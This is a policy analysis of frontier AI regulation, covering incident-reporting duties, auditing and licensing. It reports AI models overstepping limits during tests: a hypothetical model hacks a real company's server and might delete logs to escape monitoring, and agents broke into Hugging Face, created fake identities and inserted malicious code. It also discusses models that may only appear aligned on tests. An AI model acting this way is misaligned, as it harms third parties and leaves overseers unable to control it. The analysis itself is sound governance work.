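Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack. Providers must also track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures (European Union, 2024). The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). It also says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make legally cautious companies more willing to report (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A separate incident duty for high-risk AI systems does not begin until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's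 central bank.

### Recipients, deadlines and fines

California has developers report incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, while Illinois has them report to its emergency management agency and attorney general. New York is setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers. This arrangement looks the most promising because the office can write rules, add reporting requirements and charge large developers for its costs.

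California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so they can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. A report written in three days will contain less, but all three states let developers amend it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three require a report within 24 hours to the police or another suitable authority.

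California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in every two hours or less. The FRONTIER Act sets the same maximum but counts each day as a separate violation, so a developer could be fined $30 million for a report 30 days late.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | AI Act (EU) | FRONTIER Act (US bill) |
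|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Mostly takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | Duties began 2 August 2025 | Proposed July 2026; not law |
| Models | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; others by designation | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Test for heavier duties | Over $500 million revenue in previous year | Same as California | Same as California | No size test | Over 36 months: large, over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending; very large, over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
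| Public safety framework | Yes, for large developers | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, from 2028 | Not required | Yes, with federal minimum requirements |
| Report at model release | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable risk summaries | No public risk report required | Yes |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | 72 hours |
| Internal-use summaries | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every 3 months, or a schedule the office accepts | Every 3 months, or a schedule the agency accepts | No regular summary | Every 3 months, or a schedule the Under Secretary accepts |
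| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Maximum fine for failing to report | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day |

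Companies had until 2 August 2026 to comply with the European duties, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

### When a test reaches a real company

Reporting duties depend heavily on each law's wording, as a simplified version of the break-ins that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed in summer 2026 shows. Suppose a developer is testing how well an unreleased frontier model can hack. The testers tell the model that every machine it can reach is part of a simulation, but someone has connected the test to the internet by mistake. The model breaks into a real company's server and copies some files. Nobody is hurt, the damage is small, and the model doesn't try to hide what it did.

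Under the three state laws, the developer probably does not have to report this incident. Nobody accessed the model's weights, and the model did not deceive its developer. The developer may have lost control of the model, but no death or injury followed. An unsupervised cyberattack can count as a catastrophic risk, but copying a few files falls far short of the deaths or damage that the definition requires.

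The answer could change if the model had deleted its logs to escape monitoring. The states' testing exception covers only tests designed to bring out deception, and this was a test of hacking. The developer would then have to decide whether the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The FRONTIER Act probably requires a report, because it covers "loss of control" even when no one is injured and makes no exception for testing. But the bill does not define loss of control. The developer could argue that it was able to switch the model off at any time, and that the model was doing what the testers had asked, only to the wrong target. I doubt many companies would rely on that argument when they could be fined $1 million a day, but careful lawyers could disagree about it, so the bill should settle the point.

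In Europe, reporting depends on whether an event is a "serious incident". The AI Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Disabling a power company's control system might qualify, but copying a few files probably would not unless they held sensitive personal data.

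The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers to report a "covered incident" to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. The definition includes loss of control, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. A developer could argue that a loss of control happened entirely during a test and so did not have to be reported.

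There is a good argument that the exclusion for red-teaming does not apply here, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and an environment accidentally connected to the internet was not controlled. However, the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing", so the developer could rely on those words instead. Officials might answer that a break-in at a stranger's company takes place outside the test, whatever the developer had planned. A clearer rule would end the exclusion as soon as a model affects any system whose owner has not agreed to the test. The exclusion would still serve its sensible purpose of sparing developers from reporting every bad result in a laboratory.

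### How reporting fails

The first sign of a badly drawn definition of a reportable incident is a gap between what companies disclose voluntarily and what they report under the law. California will provide an early test, because from 1 January 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the first summary lists none for 2026, even though three developers disclosed break-ins during testing, the definition is probably too narrow.

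A company that reports no incidents may have had none, but it may also have failed to notice one or decided that an event fell outside the definition. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly will find and report fewer incidents and look safer than a careful competitor. Regulators should therefore ask how a developer looks for incidents before they treat an empty record as a sign of safety.

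Employees can fill some of this gap. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. SB 53 gives less protection to engineers outside the safety team, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report legal violations. Illinois has protections similar to those in SB 53, but the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act do not.

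Redactions can also make a published document useless. SB 53 lets a developer remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These are legitimate reasons, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, but it does not have to send that text to the state. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would receive unredacted frameworks and model reports. A reasonable test is whether someone who reads only the public version could tell if the developer had broken its framework, which they could not do if the redactions covered the risk thresholds and the test results.

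Anonymity creates a similar problem for the annual summaries. State officials must combine the incidents and leave out information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or security. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, almost any useful detail might identify the company, so officials are safest telling the public very little.

The most serious failure is an agency that learns of a danger and can do nothing about it. Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives and can pass them to the governor, the legislature or federal officials. The state's attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer reports late, lies or ignores its own framework. But the law does not let either office order a developer to fix a fault or delay a release. A company that follows a weak framework, reports an incident on day 14 and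 changes nothing has complied with the law. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both pair reporting with a power to restrict or shut down a model.

This failure would show in what officials do after a report arrives, such as how often they ask for more information, send technical staff to look, warn other developers or refer a case elsewhere. None of the state laws requires an agency to publish these figures. A legislature could require it at little expense, and the figures would show within a year or two whether anyone was using the reports.

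### Replacing state duties with a federal law

A company must now report to different recipients by different deadlines in three states, and a single federal duty would be simpler. But the states copied so much from each other that the burden is easy to exaggerate. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three laws are already essentially a national framework. At the signing in Illinois, Pritzker said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling, Capitol News Illinois reports.

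The White House has tried to discourage state AI laws through an executive order that threatens Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one by passing a law, which is called preemption. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the section targets. States might argue that duties already in force are not "new", and a court would then have to decide.

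The federal bill has a broader definition of an incident, larger fines and minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so replacing the states' reporting duties with federal ones would be attractive if it happened all at once. But section 9, which stops states from enforcing their duties, would take effect immediately, while much of the federal system would start later. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, state enforcement would have to end that day. The Under Secretary would have until 28 August to set up a way to receive incident reports, and large developers would not need a federal safety framework until 1 March 2028.

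Federal law would immediately require developers to publish model reports and to tell law enforcement within 24 hours about incidents that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the ordinary 72-hour report has to go through the Under Secretary's new reporting channel, which the Commerce Department would have up to six months to set up. Until then, a developer that discovered the theft of its model's weights might not be legally required to report it to any official. The gap would last longer if the department missed its deadline, because the bill does not revive the state duties in that case.

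The state laws contain a better way to move from state to federal reporting. California and New York allow their agencies to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is substantially equivalent or stricter, and to withdraw that acceptance if the federal rule no longer meets the standard. Illinois has a similar provision but also requires equivalent federal audits. Companies then avoid duplicate duties, and the state duty applies again if acceptance is withdrawn. Congress could achieve much the same by letting each state duty lapse only when its federal replacement is working.

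The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. A new Congress could reintroduce it, ideally with a different start date for section 9.

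## Supervision: auditors, verifiers and inspectors

A reporting duty gives officials the developer's own account of its models. Under supervision, an outside examiner checks that account against the company's records, what its staff say and the models. The examiner may work for a private firm or the government, and need not have any power to stop a release. It matters more that the company cannot withdraw the examiner's access when the questions become awkward. By that standard, frontier developers have faced very little supervision so far.

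Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test whether each new model can help make pathogens, and to hold back any model that scores above 60 percent. An examiner could check compliance, meaning whether the company ran the test and respected the limit. She could also assess adequacy, meaning whether the test is any good and whether 60 percent is a sensible limit. Or she could examine the model herself and judge whether it is safe enough to release.

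Compliance is the easiest of these to check, but the company writes the plan and can make it easy to follow. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic supplemented its main safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin has described it correctly, an auditor could find that the company complies fully and still know little about how safely it uses its own models.

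Loss of control is the hardest risk to assess when judging a model's safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "auditing". Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and training may only have taught a model to do well on the alignment tests. Examiners can run fairly standard tests for hacking or dangerous biology, but they can offer only an informed opinion on loss of control, so other experts need to see the evidence behind that opinion.

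### Who does the examining

In the simplest arrangement, the company hires its own auditor. Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have an independent compliance audit every year and publish a redacted version, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. OpenAI proposed a similar annual audit in its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that OpenAI's audit would test compliance with the developer's own framework, and so would not establish whether the developer's public reports were complete or its redactions justified. She suggests that developers file an unredacted version with a regulator and that someone be assigned to settle disputes over redactions. Companies would also hire the auditors promised in the White House Accord.

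Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act goes further and would require each very large developer to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO could see unredacted records at any time, and would mainly judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". If it determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then consider an emergency order.

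The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an odd test to give an auditor, because there is no accepted way to add up the benefits of a general-purpose model. A developer that expects its model to cure several diseases could use the test to justify a very large risk. The 72-hour deadline also has a gap. It starts only when the IVO reaches its conclusion, so an IVO that keeps asking for more evidence never has to refer anything. A danger that is serious but not imminent requires no referral.

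Anthropic (2026) published its proposal in June, eight days after OpenAI's. It would cover developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Within six months of enactment, they would have to engage an evaluator with access to their most capable models and unredacted risk reports. The evaluator would publish a review of the latest risk report, assessing both the report's adequacy and the models' safety. The review would cover the report's information, reasoning and redactions, and any disagreement with its conclusions about risk.

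Anthropic also suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and perhaps assign highly rated ones to developers at random. Rating the reasoning makes sense because catastrophes are rare, so an evaluator could approve unsafe models for years before one caused a catastrophe. However, the framework makes both ratings and random assignment optional, so a law could follow most of it and still let companies choose their evaluators.

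Government employees could also examine developers directly, as they do large American banks. Bank examiners often work on the premises, have a legal right to see the bank's records, and do not need its permission to return. Amodei cited this precedent in September 2026 when he committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that Anthropic chose its evaluators, while a bank cannot choose its examiners.

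Khan makes a good practical argument for government examiners. There are so few frontier laboratories that a government team might be faster to build and more independent than a new market of private assessors. But the government would have to acquire the access, methods and technical staff. Anthropic's framework also treats a government agency that can do the evaluations as the ideal.

Government examiners also need a way to make companies act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it still had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review.

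### Supervising the company as a whole

In their 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for entity-based regulation, which applies to the company that develops frontier AI, identified by features such as its research spending, instead of to individual models. This helps with capable models that compute thresholds miss, because a company remains under supervision even when it trains a smaller model.

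There is a separate argument about what examiners should look at once a company is covered. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that they should look at the company as a whole, because an accurate audit of one model can give a false impression of the company's risks. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-known product while a riskier model, perhaps an internal one with wider permissions, goes unexamined.
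- The company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous when the company combines them.
- The public product is well protected but the model weights are not, so a thief could take the model and run it without any safeguards.

The break-ins during testing that three developers disclosed in summer 2026 support this argument. An auditor who examined only released products could easily have missed them, because the faults lay partly in how the companies ran their tests. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is an early example of a broader approach. It assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. All four took part voluntarily, which suggests that competitors can accept the same examiner.

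Company-wide supervision exposes far more commercial information than examining released models alone, and it gives officials more opportunities to harass a company they dislike. Outsiders can check a finding such as "the safety culture is good" less easily than a test result. A law that identifies companies by their spending will also miss a small biotech startup with one extremely dangerous model. These are good reasons to limit what examiners may do with the information and to keep a separate rule for dangerous specialised models. They are weaker reasons to examine only released models, because that would leave out internal use and the security of the weights.

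### The AI Assurance Levels

"Independently audited" could describe three weeks of testing or several years inside a company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

At **AAL-1** (limited assurance), a small team tests one system for a few weeks or months. It can try several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off, and sees a few internal documents. The team can find obvious dangerous capabilities and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. It mostly relies on what the company tells it for the rest, so it would miss undisclosed models, deliberate concealment and capabilities that take skill to bring out.

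At **AAL-2** (moderate assurance), auditors spend months collecting their own evidence. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, read records of its decisions, interview staff and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This should expose careless practices and selective reporting of good results. It would not reliably expose a secret training run or a careful fraud, because the auditors still assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

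At **AAL-3**, high assurance, an audit lasts for years and the auditors may examine any model, system or decision. They follow major decisions as the company makes them and track its computing power to look for undisclosed training. They should catch most concealment, but might miss a deception that compromised the monitoring equipment or involved several parties. Someone other than the company must fund the audit.

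At **AAL-4** (very high assurance), auditors assume that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Several independent teams carry out unannounced inspections, test hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The proposal calls this level "treaty-grade", intended for uses such as checking an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. Governments would probably have to take part.

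| Level | Length | Rough cost | When it might be feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

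Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They stress that the costs are very uncertain. Still, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because skilled examiners and access are harder to obtain. At $5 million a year, supervision would cost $15 million over three years, or 0.3 percent of the $5 billion in revenue that helps define a very large developer in the FRONTIER Act.

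The FRONTIER Act would give an IVO a continuing right to unredacted records, which resembles AAL-3. But each developer would retain its own IVO, which normally means choosing and paying it, and AAL-3 rules out payment by the company.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 are the best evidence so far of what outside examination can achieve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. Anthropic thought that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from misaligned behaviour.

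Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their October review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

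METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026. But the reviewers attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples the company had withheld from the public version.

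METR tentatively accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the models but found the case for it inadequate. Its agreement may not last long, since the next models will be more capable. Unredacted access proved valuable because, without the withheld examples, even a careful reader of the public report would have overestimated the monitoring. The reviewers ran no tests of their own for this review, so in that respect it fell short of AAL-1.

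METR had much better access for a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Four researchers spent 11 weeks on it, using internal data and interviews with staff, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of "very low" risk from automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Supervisors should look for findings like this, because a company has an interest in deciding that it is still just below its own threshold.

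But outsiders could not check much of the November work. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence on the speed of its research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions would be easier to accept if a government body could read the full version and decide whether they were necessary.

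Anthropic began a more ambitious arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic gave up its veto over their findings but can still require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute the redactions in public but may not reveal the redacted material. These terms are much better than those of the October review, but they are still company policy, and no law would stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

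### Who pays and who chooses

An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason not to upset it. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters in a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had other staff repeat some of the auditors' measurements, and later added bonuses for accuracy.

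Under the old system, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit, though actual levels were often well above it. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone. AI is also harder to audit, because a second inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, but nobody has an equally reliable way to check a finding about loss of control. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid can affect both their audits and the company's conduct.

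The AI companies have not solved the problem of keeping evaluators financially independent. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations, although companies give it model access and usage credits (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*). Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial independence among the things an evaluator needs. Accenture will have trouble meeting that standard if Anthropic's fees become a large part of its evaluation business.

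Congress could require developers to pay into a common fund and have the Under Secretary pay the verifiers from it. The Under Secretary's office could then also assign verifiers, which would make it easier to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. Licensing alone would not stop this, because every developer could still pick the most lenient of several competent, licensed verifiers. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report each year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry. Those reports could expose a pattern of verifiers lacking independence, but a rule against replacing a verifier without a published reason would help sooner.

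### Too few examiners, and too close to the company

Random assignment works only if there are enough examiners to choose from. Anthropic concedes in its framework that there is no mature system of independent evaluation yet. According to its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic also acknowledges there that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. If most new examiners learn the job at one company's expense, that company's practices may well become the standard.

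Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting auditors and letting a lead auditor hire specialists in fields such as biology or information security. The FRONTIER Act would also let IVOs subcontract, but they would remain responsible for the whole assessment. A government short of examiners could start with the very large developers and add others as it trained more people. Licensing weak verifiers to meet a deadline would be a mistake, because a bad audit may reassure people more than no audit at all.

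Independence rules can worsen the shortage of examiners. Many of the best-qualified people have worked at a frontier developer or would like to, and a cooling-off period, which bars them from moving directly between developer and examiner jobs, excludes some of them. The rule is still worth having, because an examiner who hopes to work for a developer soon has a reason to be lenient. Better government pay would reduce that temptation without excluding anyone.

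Examiners can also adopt a company's view without any financial or career motive. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some laboratory staff. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The point about authority is clearly right. METR's published criticism of Anthropic's reports is some evidence against bias, but the METR employees now working inside Anthropic will face more social pressure than reviewers who only read a document.

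Boero reports that METR keeps this embedded team separate from its other staff. The separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it may leave the team with fewer colleagues who can challenge its judgement. Rotating examiners between companies would help, as would having a second team repeat part of the work without seeing the first team's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body to inspect the auditors themselves, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would need the full audit files, because an inspector who saw only the redacted reports could not tell whether an auditor was being cautious or had come to serve the company's interests.

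## Licensing: approval before training or release

Under voluntary agreements, reporting duties and most kinds of supervision, a developer can go ahead unless somebody stops it. If officials are slow, short of staff or confused about what a new model can do, the model still comes out on schedule. Under licensing, training or release is illegal until an authority approves it, so the developer has to wait if officials have not decided.

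Under a reporting duty, a developer that has submitted its test results can release its model on schedule even if the agency has not replied, whereas under a licence it must wait for approval. It loses sales while it waits, so it has a strong reason to give officials whatever evidence they need. Officials, however, are more likely to be blamed for approving a model that causes a disaster than for a year's delay, because few people will notice the benefits lost. A licensing agency will therefore tend to be too cautious, at least until politicians start complaining about the delays.

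The best argument for accepting that bias is that some harms cannot be compensated. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* gives the example of a chemical plant explosion, after which insurance, bonds and compensation funds can pay the victims. These remedies work only if money can repair the damage, so the law can address a large enough catastrophe only by acting before it happens.

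### What a licence can cover

A law could license the company, the training run, the company's internal use of a model, or the model's public release. Each kind of license would address different risks.

| Licence for | What the developer has to show | Risks it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Good security, competent staff, an honest record | Theft of weights, careless management | A surprising ability in one model |
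| A training run | Expected capabilities, security and testing plans | Secret or badly guarded training | Abilities that nobody predicted |
| Internal use | Test results, limits on what the model can reach | Escape, sabotage and break-ins during the company's own work | Misuse by customers |
| Public release | Test results with the customers' safeguards switched on | Misuse by customers and criminals | Everything that happens before release |

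Governments could enforce a company licence by controlling the supply of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that only developers who accept oversight should be able to accumulate the huge numbers of advanced chips that frontier training needs. This seems more practical than trying to find an unlicensed company after it has trained its model.

**The training run.** The same paper proposes that developers first be required to notify the government of a planned run, then to assess its risks, and eventually to get approval before starting, as regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. To catch secret runs, an auditor could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that answers late may be running undeclared training. This check would show the auditor whether the chip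 is in use, but not what it is computing.

The weakness of a training licence is that officials must rely on predictions about the model, because they can't test one that does not exist yet. They can inspect the developer's security, so the licence is best at catching poor security, which is serious enough to justify a check. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of a recent model to strengthen its security, so at least one developer has found such a delay bearable.

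The licence for internal use is the hardest to define, because a developer has to run a model to test it. A workable law would probably allow testing in a sealed environment under the training licence. It would then require a new approval before the model could write the company's code, reach the internet or help train its successor.

A developer can release a model by offering access through its own servers or by publishing the weights. It can later add safeguards to a hosted model or switch it off, but it can do neither once the weights are published. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats training, access through a company's servers and publication of weights as three separate points for approval. That is sensible because officials can still correct a mistake about a hosted model.

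### The internal-use gap

A licence required only for release, like a duty to report at release, does not cover the period when the company alone is using the model.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, a system it had no plans to release. The company thought Model 2 was noticeably better than its best public model at many internal tasks and used it heavily for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also admitted that it was less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Anthropic would not have needed approval for Model 2 under a law that licensed only release.

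The debate intensified on 24 November, when Axios published a report citing more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees doubted that the companies could safely release their strongest models, and some wanted to stop training new ones, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

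The incidents of summer 2026 support the spokesperson. During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Unreleased models took part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project. A release licence would not have prevented this harm, because it came from testing.

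A release licence could make the problem worse. The harder it is to get permission to sell a model, the more reason a developer has to keep it in-house. The developer could use the model to write software, design drugs or speed up its own research, and sell only the results. The public would have less access to the technology, and the company's lead would grow.

Lawmakers and lawyers have begun to notice the gap. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the EU's AI Act may apply to models they never release. After the November report, Senator Brian Schatz called delaying action until 2027 "absolutely indefensible", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly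 Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, and Model 2 was one of these. An agency that had to approve each version would delay ordinary research and learn little from most of the applications. A better rule might require approval only when a model is clearly more capable than any the company already has a licence to use, and the company wants to give the model wide access to company systems. The developer would usually be the first to know that a model met these conditions, so an internal-use licence will depend on the developer's honesty unless there are inspectors inside the company.

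### How an approval would work

*Governing AI R&D* defines "approval regulation" as a system in which a company must demonstrate safety before it may develop or market a product. No country has a full version of such a system for frontier models. The procedure below combines the steps in that paper with those in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

1. **Application.** Before training, the developer tells the agency how much computing power it will use, what it expects the model to be able to do, how it will protect the weights and which tests it will run.
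2. **Safety case.** The developer submits a structured argument that the activity is acceptably safe. One branch might claim that the model will not help a novice to make a pathogen, with test results as evidence. Another might claim that a thief could not copy the weights. Anyone who rejects the conclusion should be able to point to the claim that fails.
3. **Testing.** Government or independent examiners check the important claims for themselves. They need access to the model and perhaps to the weights.
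4. **Decision.** The agency approves or refuses, or sends the developer away to run more tests, add safeguards or retrain the model on different data.
5. **Conditions.** An approval can limit who uses the model, which tools it can reach and how closely the developer must monitor it. An agency with doubts could allow a thousand vetted users before it allowed a hundred million.
6. **Later review.** The developer reports problems and applies again after a substantial change. The agency can tighten the conditions or withdraw the licence.

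The agency would decide at least twice, once before training and once before release, and a third time if internal use needed its own approval. Three decisions of 30 days each would delay the developer by 90 days if no other work could happen meanwhile. At its recent pace, the computation used to train frontier models would grow by roughly 40 percent in that time. The real delay could be shorter, because companies already spend months planning a large training run and can run their own tests while the agency runs its tests.

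The effect of a licensing system depends largely on what happens when the agency misses a deadline. If the developer may then go ahead, the system is a waiting period, like American merger review, in which companies notify the government and can usually complete the deal if it does not object in time. If the developer must wait indefinitely, the agency can block a model by never deciding. Khan suggests a time-limited extension, which seems the best of the three options because it gives the agency more time but requires it to explain itself or decide by a known date.

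### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wanted regulation modelled on bodies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Mark and Scher add the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). All three agencies approve dangerous products in advance, but each is an imperfect model for AI for different reasons.

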